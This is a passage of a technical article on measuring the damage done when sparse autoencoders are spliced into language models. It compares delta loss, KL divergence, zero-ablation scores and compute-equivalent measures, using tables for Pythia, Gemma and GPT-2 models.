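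Later the same year, some of the researchers who wrote the zero-ablation score as an equation used delta loss instead. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU autoencoder, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The researchers compared it with the gated and TopK designs at three layers of Gemma 2 9B by plotting delta loss against L0. They called delta loss their primary measure of accuracy and used unexplained variance as a secondary one. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum and colleagues) also reported the increase in loss for its autoencoders.

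### Nine models with one recipe

Delisle and Tan measured the delta loss for nine models, using the same recipe to train the autoencoders. Each is a TopK autoencoder with 64 active latents and four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. They trained each one on the residual stream after a middle layer, using five million tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They spliced one autoencoder per model into the forward pass on 256 held-out passages of at most 128 tokens.

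The last column of the table gives the share of variance the autoencoders fail to explain once the single dominant direction is left out. It comes from a separate test on 200,000 tokens. The perplexity figures follow from the delta losses.

| Model | Clean loss (nats) | Delta loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity | Variance unexplained outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 8.4% | 22% |
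| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 8.4% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 9.3% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 9.3% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 11.4% | 23% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 12.2% | 33% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 17.3% | 15% |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 19.2% | 11% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 26.9% | 28% |

The delta losses range from 0.080 to 0.238 nats, and unexplained variance predicts them poorly. Pythia-70M's autoencoders leave the least variance unexplained, but its delta loss is the second highest in the table. Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B both have activations of 4,096 numbers and autoencoders that leave similar shares of variance unexplained, but the splice raises the loss 2.7 times as much in Pythia-6.9B.

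The four Pythia models share a tokenizer and are scored on the same 17,571 predictions, so their delta losses are the easiest to compare. Delta loss falls as the models grow from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then more than doubles at 6.9 billion. With the autoencoder spliced in, the 6.9B model predicts slightly worse than the untouched 1.4B model. Its activations have twice as many dimensions as the 1.4B model's, but its autoencoder still has only 64 active latents to reconstruct them. The autoencoders were also trained on only five million tokens, compared with eight billion for those in *Jumping Ahead*.

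Comparing designs within one model is even safer. When Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, the delta loss in Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, so the rise in perplexity fell from 12.2 to 6.7 percent. In Pythia-70M, the same change lowered the delta loss by only 0.001 nats.

### Where nats stop being comparable

The loss increase per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. On Delisle and Tan's passages, GPT-2 makes 17,558 predictions and the Gemma models make 18,097, because their tokenizers split text differently and some add a token at the start. GPT-2's delta loss per token is slightly higher than Gemma-2-9B's (0.0805 against 0.0804), but multiplying by the number of predictions reverses the order, with about 1,414 extra nats for GPT-2 and 1,455 for Gemma-2-9B. The difference is trivial here, but tokenizers diverge much more on code or non-English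 text. Dividing the total by the number of characters or bytes would remove this problem.

The choice of text matters more. Pythia-70M has a clean loss of 4.54 nats on Delisle and Tan's short Wikipedia passages and 3.44 nats in Mendoza-Smith's evaluation. Splicing in an autoencoder with 64 active latents after layer 3 raised the loss by 0.18 nats in Delisle and Tan's evaluation and by about 0.49 nats in Mendoza-Smith's, so Mendoza-Smith's autoencoder seems to do almost three times as much damage. Some of that gap may come from differences between the autoencoders. But Delisle and Tan trained and tested theirs on the same collection of articles, which probably helped it. The two loss increases are therefore not comparable, even though neither depends on an ablation baseline.

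Even on the same text and with the same tokenizer, the same increase in loss can represent very different losses of ability. A splice might raise the loss from 4.5 to 5.0 nats in a weak model and from 1.5 to 2.0 in a strong one. Perplexity rises by 65 percent in both cases, from 90 to 148 and from 4.5 to 7.4 respectively. But a model gets from 5.0 to 4.5 quickly, early in training, by learning which words are common and which often occur together, while getting from 2.0 to 1.5 may take most of a very large training run.

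No model can bring its loss on real text to zero. Suppose the lowest attainable loss on this text is 1.3 nats. The loss above that floor is the reducible loss, which more training compute could still remove. The splice raises the reducible loss from 3.2 to 3.7 nats in the weak model, an increase of 16 percent, and from 0.2 to 0.7 nats in the strong model, an increase of 250 percent. Delta loss is 0.5 nats for both splices, so by that measure they are equally harmful. Correcting for this requires converting nats into training compute.

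### KL divergence

Delta loss is also limited because, at each position, it uses only the probability of the token that actually came next. A splice could rearrange the probabilities of all the other tokens without changing the loss at that position.

KL divergence compares the full distributions. Let *P* be the clean model's distribution over the next token and *Q* the spliced model's. The divergence from clean to spliced is

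$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\, \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the result is in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Researchers average it over the positions in a text, as they do with the loss.

The two measures are closely related. At a position where the real next token is *t*, the clean model's loss is −log *P*(*t*) and the spliced model's is −log *Q*(*t*). Subtracting gives

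$$\Delta_t = -\log Q(t) + \log P(t) = \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

This is the same log ratio that appears in the KL divergence. The only difference is how each measure averages it. Let *D*(*v*) be how often token *v* really follows this context. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \sum_v D(v)\, \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\, \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Delta loss weights the log ratio by the real next-token frequencies, *D*, while KL divergence weights it by the clean model's probabilities, *P*. If *D* equals *P*, the two measures are equal in expectation.

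Real models match the text only approximately. Rewriting the expected delta loss shows what happens then:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, Q) - \mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, P)$$

Delta loss is the spliced model's loss on the text minus the clean model's loss. It can be zero when the two models make different predictions that fit the text equally well, and it is negative when the splice happens to make the predictions fit better. KL divergence from *P* to *Q* measures how much the two models' predictions differ from each other.

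### A worked example

Take a vocabulary of three tokens. At some position the clean model predicts *P* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the spliced model predicts *Q* = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The change in loss depends on which token comes next:

| Real next token | log(*P*/*Q*), the change in loss | Weight in the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| First | log(0.5/0.6) = −0.18 | 0.5 |
| Second | log(0.3/0.2) = +0.41 | 0.3 |
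| Third | log(0.2/0.2) = 0 | 0.2 |

If the first token comes next, the delta loss at this position is −0.18 nats, so the splice seems to have improved the model. The KL divergence is 0.5 × (−0.18) + 0.3 × 0.41 + 0 = 0.03 nats whichever token comes next.

Suppose that this context occurs many times. If the three tokens follow it 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, as the clean model predicts, the average delta loss approaches 0.03 nats, which matches the KL divergence. If they follow it 70, 10 and 20 percent of the time, the clean model gave the first token too low a probability, and the splice corrects some of that error. The average delta loss is then −0.09 nats. At about 55, 25 and 20 percent, the gains and losses cancel, so the average delta loss is zero even though the splice has changed the predictions just as much as before and the KL divergence is still 0.03 nats.

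The same cancellation happens across positions. If a splice lowers the loss by 0.3 nats on half the tokens of a text and raises it by 0.3 nats on the other half, the delta loss is zero. KL divergence is never negative at any position, so an improvement at one position can't offset damage at another.

The two near-constant autoencoders at the attention output of layer 27 in Gemma-7B lower the loss, so they look better than a perfect reconstruction by delta loss, but they would have to look worse by KL divergence.

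### How much text each measure needs

Cancellation also makes the delta loss noisy. In the example with matching frequencies, the change in loss at a single position is −0.18, 0.41 or 0 nats, with an average of only 0.03 and a standard deviation of about 0.25. Estimating that average to within 10 percent would take roughly 7,000 such positions. The KL divergence gives it exactly from one position, because it averages over all possible next tokens instead of using only the one that occurs in the text.

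When a splice changes the predictions only slightly, the variance of the log ratio is about twice the KL divergence. The random error in a delta loss averaged over *N* independent positions is then roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}}{N}}$$

Delisle and Tan don't list KL divergences in their table of nine models, but if GPT-2's is close to its delta loss of 0.08 nats, the sampling error in that delta loss over 17,558 predictions is about 0.003 nats. That is small enough to distinguish most of the models but far too large to distinguish GPT-2 from Gemma-2-9B. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 120 times as many predictions, which would reduce the error to about 0.0003 nats. These estimates are rough because neighboring tokens are not independent. KL divergence also has sampling error, because some contexts are more sensitive to the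 splice than others, but the choice of next token doesn't add to it.

An experiment by Delisle and Tan on single latents fits this account. They trained ten autoencoders on GPT-2 from different random starting points, switched off one latent at a time, and ranked the latents by the effect on either the loss or the KL divergence. They then checked how many of the top 50 recurred in another run. A latent counted as recurring if the other run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. For autoencoders that handled the dominant direction separately, 65 percent of the latents ranked by loss recurred, compared with 77 percent of those ranked by KL divergence. The 95 percent intervals, 59 to 69 and 74 to 82, don't overlap.

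Ranking latents by KL divergence instead of loss increase did not help the ordinary autoencoders in the same experiment. About 5 percent of their top 50 latents recurred across runs under either ranking, because both measures rank the latents that jointly reproduce the dominant direction highest, and those latents differ from run to run. Leaving the first token of each text out of the ranking raised the figures to 70 percent for loss and 80 percent for KL divergence, without retraining.

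The evidence for whole autoencoders is more mixed. In Chanin's audit, KL divergence ranked the four similar variants more consistently across runs than the loss did, but differences between the variants accounted for a smaller share of the variation in KL divergence than in the loss.

### Is the whole distribution worth preserving?

KL divergence is a strong choice when the aim is to understand a particular model. The autoencoder's reconstruction is supposed to stand in for the model's own activations, so it has failed if it changes the model's predictions, even if the new predictions fit the text equally well. KL divergence also takes into account tokens that did not come next. Suppose a clean model gives 30 percent to "Paris" and 30 percent to "Lyon", and the spliced model gives 30 percent to "Paris" and almost nothing to "Lyon". Wherever "Paris" comes next, the loss is unchanged, but the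 KL divergence reflects the drop for "Lyon".

One objection to KL divergence is that some of the distribution it compares may be noise. A trained model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including tens of thousands that make no sense in context, and many of the differences among those tiny probabilities are probably accidents of training. Some larger errors probably are too. If the real frequencies in the worked example are 70, 10 and 20 percent, the splice moves the prediction closer to them, yet the KL divergence is still 0.03 nats. If the clean model's error was an accident with no structure behind it, an autoencoder can drop it without losing anything researchers wanted to explain.

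Weighting by *P* limits the first part of this objection, because a token to which both models give a probability of one in a million adds almost nothing to the sum. Disagreement over nonsense tokens therefore matters only if it involves a lot of probability in total. The objection is stronger for larger errors, but how much it matters depends on the researcher's purpose. A researcher who wants a compact account of what a model knows about language may be glad to lose its accidental errors, but one investigating why a model makes a particular mistake needs an autoencoder that reproduces it. The delta loss would be lower for an autoencoder that removes the mistake.

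Another objection is that a KL divergence of 0.1 nats may reflect more lost structure in a stronger model than in a weaker one, because much of what distinguishes a strong model affects few tokens. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a thousand and the splice destroys it. If the probability of the right token falls from 90 percent to 1 percent, the KL divergence at that token is about 3.8 nats, but the average over the text rises by only 0.004 nats. A divergence of 0.1 nats could therefore come from the loss of some 25 such skills or from slightly blurred predictions everywhere. A weak model has fewer rare skills to lose, so the same figure is more likely to come from blurring.

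Delta loss is no better on this point. If the right token does come next in those places, losing the skill adds about 0.0045 nats to the average loss. Because the two measures agree when a model matches the text, KL divergence has the same problem as delta loss near the floor, where small differences in nats represent a large share of the improvement from training. KL divergence removes cancellation, but it is still hard to tell from an average over tokens which abilities survived.

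Researchers can compute both delta loss and KL divergence from the same two forward passes. Karvonen and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues evaluated their autoencoders with both. If delta loss is near zero but KL divergence is sizable, the splice changed the predictions without making them worse on that text.

### KL scores that bring the baseline back

A raw KL divergence needs no baseline, but papers often turn it into a score that does. Karvonen and colleagues include KL divergence among SAEBench's core measures. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, write the benchmark's KL score as

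$$\text{KL score} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{spliced}})}{\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{zero}})}$$

where $P_{\text{zero}}$ is the model's prediction when zeros replace the residual stream. This has the same form as the fraction of loss recovered and the same weakness. If zero ablation makes the model guess uniformly over *V* tokens, the denominator is ln *V* minus the entropy of the clean model's predictions, which is the loss the model expects to have given its own confidence. For a model whose confidence matches its accuracy, the entropy is about equal to the clean loss. The denominator is then ln *V* minus the clean loss, exactly the gap that inflates the older score. In Gemma-7B it would be about 9.9 nats, so a KL score of 99 percent would allow a divergence of 0.1 nats. If the zero-ablated model makes confident wrong predictions instead, the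 denominator grows and the score becomes more lenient.

One difference is that the KL score can't exceed 1, because a divergence can't be negative. It can still fall below 0.

Gupte and colleagues studied whether an autoencoder trained on one model still works on a compressed version of that model. They tested existing residual-stream autoencoders before and after pruning the models, which sets some of their weights to zero. Magnitude pruning, the crudest method, removes the smallest weights. The table gives both scores, averaged over the layers tested, before and after magnitude pruning removed half the weights.

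| Model | KL score | Loss recovered | KL score after pruning | Loss recovered after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 98.7% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.1% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| Pythia-70M | 92.6% | 92.4% | 64.2% | 87.4% |

Before pruning, the two scores differ by at most 0.3 points in any model, as the derivation predicts for models that match the text fairly well. After pruning, the KL score in Pythia-70M falls to 64 percent, while the fraction of loss recovered falls only to 87 percent. A likely reason is that the pruned model's probabilities no longer resemble the real frequencies in the text, so a splice can change them a lot without adding much loss. But pruning may also have changed the two scores' denominators by different amounts. The raw divergences and losses could show which explanation is right,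 but the scores alone can't.

The choice of score affects which pruning method looks better. Gupte and colleagues also tested Wanda and SparseGPT, which use the model's activations to choose which weights to remove. In both Gemma models, Wanda has the higher KL score and SparseGPT has the higher fraction of loss recovered. For Gemma-2-2B, the KL scores are 98.7 percent for Wanda and 98.6 percent for SparseGPT, and the loss scores are 98.4 and 98.7 percent. Each pruned model has its own clean predictions and zero-ablation figures, so this reversal may again come from the denominators.

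KL scores also make large differences look small, as the older score does. Gupte and colleagues point out that after magnitude pruning, KL scores in Gemma-2-2B's middle layers still look reasonable, falling from 98.9 to 96.4 percent, while scores on tests that edit individual latents collapse. One such test measures how well switching off latents removes an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession, and its score falls from 0.30 to 0.13. Gupte and colleagues take this as evidence that measures averaged over all latents miss serious damage. That is partly true, but the KL score's distance from 100 percent roughly tripled, so it reflected more of the damage than the small drop suggests.

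Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, report a larger disagreement between the two scores. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, adding a penalty for spreading one concept over several similar latents. In their results, every design except Matryoshka recovered the loss fully, meaning that the spliced model predicted the text at least as well as the clean one. But with 100 active latents, the KL scores were about 96 percent, so about 4 percent of the zero-ablation divergence remained even when the loss did not increase.

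Cancellation could explain this, since the splice can change many predictions without changing the average loss. But the cancellation would have to be unusually complete. With a different set of autoencoders in the middle layers of the same model, Gupte and colleagues found that the two scores fell short of 100 percent by almost equal amounts, 1.1 and 1.2 points. Whatever the cause, a KL score of 96 percent does not support Jin and colleagues' description of the spliced models as strictly adhering to the original's behavior. The score also does not distinguish the designs well. Over five training runs, it was 96.28 percent with the new penalty and 96.21 percent without it, and the 95 percent intervals overlap.

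Jin and colleagues also write the formula with the divergences reversed:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{spliced}} \,\|\, P_{\text{clean}})}{\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{zero}} \,\|\, P_{\text{clean}})}$$

The order matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. The clean-to-spliced divergence is large when the spliced model gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the clean model. The reverse is large when the spliced model gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the clean model. For small changes, the two are nearly equal. In the worked example, the clean-to-spliced divergence is 0.030 nats and the reverse is 0.028.

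For larger changes the gap can be wide. Suppose the clean model predicts (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the splice makes it overconfident at (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), and zero ablation gives a uniform guess:

| Direction | Clean and spliced (nats) | Clean and zero-ablated (nats) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From clean, as in Gupte and colleagues | 0.462 | 0.446 | −4% |
| To clean, as in Jin and colleagues | 0.247 | 0.430 | 42% |

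The predictions are the same in both rows, but the splice scores slightly worse than a uniform guess under one formula and achieves almost half of the possible recovery under the other.

Both papers used SAEBench to compute their scores, so the two formulas may describe the same calculation, which one paper gives with the arguments reversed. Only the clean-to-spliced form is simply related to the delta loss. The reverse form averages the log ratio over the spliced model's predictions, so it would not match the delta loss even if the clean model fitted the text perfectly.

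## Which smaller model would match the spliced model's loss?

An extra half a nat of loss does much more damage to a strong model than to a weak one, so Gao and colleagues suggest measuring the damage in training compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent, is the share of the original model's pretraining compute needed to train an intact model that predicts text as well as the spliced one. At 100 percent the splice does no harm, and at 10 percent an intact model trained with a tenth of the compute would predict text equally well.

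Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder, which has 16 million latents, for 40 billion tokens on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network. It scores 98.2 percent against zero ablation, a figure they report only in a footnote, "for completeness". But with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

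Gao and colleagues do not give the clean, spliced and zero-ablation losses alongside these two figures, or the curve they used to convert loss to compute, so a reader can't check the 10 percent. They also studied a series of models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, so they had smaller models to compare with. They ran all their experiments on contexts of 64 tokens. Models predict better with more preceding text, so the comparison is fair only if the smaller models' losses also come from short contexts.

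### From nats to compute

Language models improve with training compute along a fairly regular curve, which researchers often write as

$$L(C) = E + aC^{-b}$$

Here *C* is the training compute, *E* is the floor, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to a set of training runs. The second term is the reducible loss. Call it *r* for the clean model, and let *C′* be the compute that would produce an intact model with the spliced loss. With Δ for the delta loss,

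$$r = aC^{-b}, \qquad r + \Delta = a(C')^{-b}$$

Dividing the second equation by the first removes *a*:

$$\frac{r + \Delta}{r} = \left(\frac{C'}{C}\right)^{-b} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{C'}{C} = \left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{r}\right)^{-1/b}$$

The compute share therefore depends on the delta loss as a fraction of the reducible loss, and on the exponent *b*.

The best-known values come from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. Its floor is 1.69 nats. One part of the reducible loss falls with the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.34, and the other falls with the number of training tokens, with an exponent of 0.28. If a developer always splits compute optimally between parameters and tokens, both parts shrink at the same rate, and *b* is 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154.

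Suppose a model has a clean loss of 2.0 nats, of which 0.31 nats is reducible, and a splice adds 0.1 nats. The splice raises the reducible loss by 32 percent. A model trained with 1.32 to the power −6.5, or about 16 percent, of the original model's compute would match the spliced model's loss.

The result is so low because the exponent 1/*b* is large. Raising the reducible loss by 1 percent wastes about 6 percent of the compute, and raising it by 10 percent wastes almost half.

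The constants are uncertain. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed Hoffmann's data from a published figure, refitted the formula, and got a floor of about 1.82 nats and a *b* of about 0.178. With these values, the same splice leaves about 8 percent of the compute instead of 16. The table shows both answers for a model with a clean loss of 2.0 nats, along with the fraction of loss recovered if the gap between baseline and clean loss is 10 nats.

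| Delta loss (nats) | Fraction of loss recovered | Compute share, original constants | Compute share, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 81% | 74% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 38% | 25% |
| 0.10 | 99.0% | 16% | 8% |
| 0.20 | 98.0% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 0.50 | 95.0% | 0.2% | 0.06% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the floor. Changing only the floor, from 1.69 to 1.82, lowers the share for a delta loss of 0.1 nats from 16 to 6 percent. Changing only the exponent raises it from 16 to 21 percent. The floor has a large effect because the clean loss is close to it, so raising it by 0.13 nats removes over 40 percent of the reducible loss.

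The formula also works in reverse. If GPT-4's curve had the Chinchilla exponent, a compute share of 10 percent would mean that the splice raised GPT-4's reducible loss by 43 percent, or by 51 percent with the refitted exponent. Suppose the gap between GPT-4's zero-ablation loss and its clean loss was 10 nats. The score of 98.2 percent then implies a delta loss of 0.18 nats and a reducible loss of about 0.4. Both values are plausible for a strong model, so the two published figures are at least compatible.

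### A borrowed floor

The Chinchilla constants may not fit every model whose losses are public. Gemma-7B is used as an example here because its clean and spliced losses are known for gated autoencoders at layer 13. The fourth column below uses the Chinchilla floor, and the last column keeps the same exponent but assumes a floor of 2.2 nats.

| L0 | Delta loss (nats) | Score against zero ablation | Compute share, floor of 1.69 | Compute share, floor of 2.2 |
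|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 0.472 | 98.30% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 13.1 | 0.209 | 99.25% | 24% | 5% |
| 31.8 | 0.106 | 99.62% | 47% | 17% |
| 62.6 | 0.066 | 99.76% | 62% | 32% |
| 146.1 | 0.036 | 99.87% | 76% | 52% |

Besiroglu's refitted constants agree with the fourth column to within about a percentage point in every row. This agreement is misleading because both fits describe the same training runs, on DeepMind's text and with DeepMind's tokenizer, and neither used Gemma. Gemma's vocabulary is several times larger than Chinchilla's, so its tokens are longer on average and the floor per token is probably higher. A floor of 2.2 nats is only a guess, though not an absurd one, and it halves the share for the autoencoder with 62.6 active latents.

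The spread within each column is more reliable than the individual values. The five scores against zero ablation lie within 1.6 points of each other, whereas the compute shares differ by a factor of more than ten, whichever floor is used. For a given model and text, the compute share falls as the delta loss rises, so the two measures rank the autoencoders in the same order.

### Matching against real models

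Researchers don't need a fitted scaling law if the model's family includes smaller models. They can measure the losses of the spliced model and each intact smaller model on the same evaluation text, then see where the spliced model's loss falls among the others. The models must share a tokenizer and training data.

The losses that Delisle and Tan measured for four models in the Pythia family allow a rough calculation. Pythia-6.9B has a clean loss of 2.967 nats, and the splice adds 0.238, for a total of 3.205. The intact Pythia-1.4B has a loss of 3.190, so the spliced model predicts about as well as a Pythia model with a fifth of its parameters. All the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, and training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the smaller model also took about a fifth of the compute to train.

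Against a uniform guess over Pythia's vocabulary, which has a loss of about 10.8 nats, the same splice scores 97 percent.

For two of the other Pythia models, the data also include a smaller Pythia model. The spliced loss of each of the two falls between the losses of two intact models, so the sizes below are interpolated by assuming that loss is linear in the logarithm of the parameter count.

| Model | Clean loss (nats) | Spliced loss (nats) | Size of intact model with the same loss | Share of parameters |
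|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 4.112 | about 130 million | 80% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 3.298 | about 1.0 billion | 74% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 3.205 | about 1.3 billion | 19% |

The first two shares are probably too high. Loss falls more slowly as models grow, so near the larger model, a given increase in loss corresponds to a bigger drop in size than a straight line suggests. Parameter counts also don't track compute well in the smallest models, where embeddings are a large part of the total. The figure for Pythia-6.9B hardly depends on the straight line because its spliced loss is so close to the loss of an actual model.

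Sampling error is a minor problem by comparison. There are only 17,571 predictions, but every model is scored on the same text, so hard passages raise every loss together. An error of 0.01 nats would move the 19 percent by only about one percentage point. The kind of text is a bigger concern. The passages are short extracts from Wikipedia, and the gap between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B could be wider or narrower on longer texts or on code. The autoencoders are also small and briefly trained, so the 19 percent doesn't show the best that an autoencoder for Pythia-6.9B could achieve.

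The direct method also tests the borrowed constants. For Pythia-6.9B, the Chinchilla law gives a compute share of 33 percent and the refitted law gives 35 percent, both well above the 19 percent from the actual models. Part of the difference comes from definition, since the laws assume that a developer with less compute would cut both parameters and training tokens, while the Pythia models differ only in parameters. But the laws would be off for this text anyway, because their loss floor was fitted to other text with another tokenizer.

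Many models have no suitable smaller models in the same family. EleutherAI, an open research group, spliced an autoencoder into layer 11 of Google's Gemma 2 9B and expected the resulting loss to be equivalent to "significantly less compute". It could not say how much less because it had no access to the model's loss curves. Delisle and Tan's measurements for the same model, with their own autoencoder, give a partial answer. The spliced loss of 2.964 nats is a little over a third of the way from the intact 9B model's loss (2.884) to the intact 2B model's (3.107). That places it near a hypothetical Gemma model with 5 or 6 billion parameters. However, Google trained the two models on different numbers of tokens, so this fraction can't be read as a share of compute.

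Saved checkpoints from a model's own training run could stand in for missing smaller models in its family. A checkpoint from a tenth of the way through training has used a tenth of the compute. But developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which reduces the loss. An early checkpoint hasn't gone through this stage, so it predicts worse than a finished model trained with the same compute. The spliced model's loss would therefore match a later checkpoint than it should, making the autoencoder look better than it is.

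### The case against compute

Leo Gao raised the idea before his paper came out. In April 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced their gated autoencoders on the AI Alignment Forum, and Gao asked in the comments why they used zero ablation as the baseline. He suspected that with that baseline, GPT-2 would recover 90 percent of GPT-4's loss, although GPT-2 obviously explains only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do. He suggested the loss of compute efficiency as a more natural measure.

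The Pythia figures support his claim. If Pythia-160M, which has about 2 percent of Pythia-6.9B's parameters, replaced the larger model entirely, it would recover 87 percent of the loss relative to a uniform guess. Pythia-70M, with 1 percent of the parameters, would recover 80 percent. The uniform guess is often a stricter baseline than zero ablation.

Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the gated paper, both replied. Nanda agreed that zero ablation was "pretty sketchy" but thought it would be hard to get the scaling laws precise enough for Gao's measure. He also pointed out that the choice of baseline did not matter for a paper that only compares two designs. Conmy said they had used zeros mainly for continuity with earlier work, and that an updated version would include tables of all the losses so that anyone could rescale them. The Gemma-7B comparisons above all rely on those tables.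 Conmy objected that measuring compute takes a lot of extra work, because it requires facts about smaller language models that the autoencoder alone does not provide. He also objected that the measure transfers badly between sites, since splicing into an attention output barely affects the loss while splicing into the residual stream affects it a lot. He expected it to be a useful supplement to loss recovered but not a replacement.

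Gao answered that smaller models take little compute compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them. This answer works well for a company like OpenAI, or for anyone who uses Pythia. It is less helpful to a researcher studying a single released model, as EleutherAI's experience with Gemma shows.

Nanda's worry about precision seems the most serious of the three. For a strong model, two fits to the same data give estimates that differ by a factor of two, and a plausible error in the floor can change the estimate even more. The problem is worst for the strongest models because their clean loss is closest to the floor. Raw nats are also most misleading for these models. Measuring actual sibling models avoids the fitted law, but only the developer has the siblings of the largest models.

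Conmy's observation about sites is correct. With the Chinchilla constants, the three autoencoders at layer 13 of Gemma-7B that have about 22 active latents each would leave 96 percent of the compute at the attention output, 84 percent at the MLP output and 3 percent in the residual stream. The residual stream figure is so low partly because that autoencoder has the standard design and most of its latents never became active. It raises the loss by 0.642 nats, more than any of the gated autoencoders compared earlier. Deleting the MLP output altogether would still leave 72 percent, so the 84 percent there is less impressive than it looks. Gao replied that any measure based on reconstruction has this problem, because different parts of a model contain information of different importance.

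Conmy then withdrew the objection, on the grounds that one could always rescale the compute figure to get a "compute efficiency recovered". The natural way to do this is to compare logarithms:

$$1 - \frac{\log(\text{compute share after the splice})}{\log(\text{compute share after deletion})} = 1 - \frac{\log(1 + \Delta_{\text{splice}}/r)}{\log(1 + \Delta_{\text{deletion}}/r)}$$

The exponent *b* cancels, so only the floor is open to dispute. For the MLP autoencoder the result is 46 percent, almost the same as its 47 percent for loss recovered. The two are close because, when both increases in loss are small compared with *r*, each logarithm is nearly proportional to its increase, and the formula reduces to approximately the one for loss recovered.

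So the rescaling works for MLP and attention outputs, but it adds little there and again requires a baseline. It fails in the residual stream. Zero ablation at layer 13 gives a loss of 30 nats, and no normal training run ends with a loss that high, because even an untrained model does about as well as a uniform guess. The baseline therefore has no corresponding share of compute.

### Do most autoencoders keep less than a tenth?

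Some interpretability researchers have guessed that most autoencoders keep between 1 and 10 percent of their model's compute, or less, and that none keeps as much as half except in models so weak that they have little performance to lose. The GPT-4 result is at the top of that range. Pythia-6.9B is at about 20 percent, and Pythia-1.4B seems to be well above half, even if the straight line overestimates it.

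The guess therefore looks too pessimistic for small models. Delisle and Tan's tests were also fairly easy, because the autoencoders had trained on articles from the same collection and used 64 active latents, more than many researchers would like to interpret. The guess is more plausible for strong models and sparser autoencoders. The same delta loss is a larger part of a strong model's reducible loss. In the earlier comparison of two models that both lose half a nat, with a floor of 1.3 nats, the weak model would keep 39 percent of its compute and the strong one 0.03 percent.

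Stronger models may also be harder to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family need larger autoencoders to reach the same squared error, and their error falls more slowly as the autoencoder grows.

Adding latents alone probably won't close the gap. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to the squared error of their GPT-4 autoencoders has its own floor. At 128 active latents, the predicted error is 23 percent of the activations' variance with 16 million latents and 18 percent with unlimited latents, though the second figure extrapolates far beyond anything they trained. Still, delta loss tracks squared error at a fixed L0, so some damage would probably remain however large the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues suggest that the floor might reflect either structure in the activations that a sparse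 sum does not capture or plain noise. Losing noise that the later layers ignore would not lower the compute share, so that measure could help to tell the two apart.

Analyzing a whole circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, and the added loss can accumulate. If one splice adds 0.1 nats to a clean loss of 2.0 and three splices add 0.3, the compute share under the Chinchilla constants drops from 16 percent with one splice to about 1 percent with three. The increases may not simply add, however. The total would be smaller if an earlier autoencoder had already lost some of the information that later ones would discard. It would be larger if later autoencoders did worse than usual because they received distorted activations unlike their training data.

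### Equal loss, different abilities

GPT-4 with an autoencoder spliced in has the same average loss as a model with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, but the two may be bad at different things.

Suppose that one token in a hundred depends on a rare fact. A large model gives the right token a probability of 50 percent in those places, a small model gives it 1 percent, and the two are equally good everywhere else. The small model's average loss is then higher by about 0.04 nats. Suppose also that splicing an autoencoder into the large model makes every correct token lose 4 percent of its probability. This also raises the large model's average loss by about 0.04 nats. The compute measure therefore rates the spliced model and the small model as equal, even though the spliced model still gives the right token a probability of 48 percent where a rare fact is needed, compared with the small model's 1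 percent.

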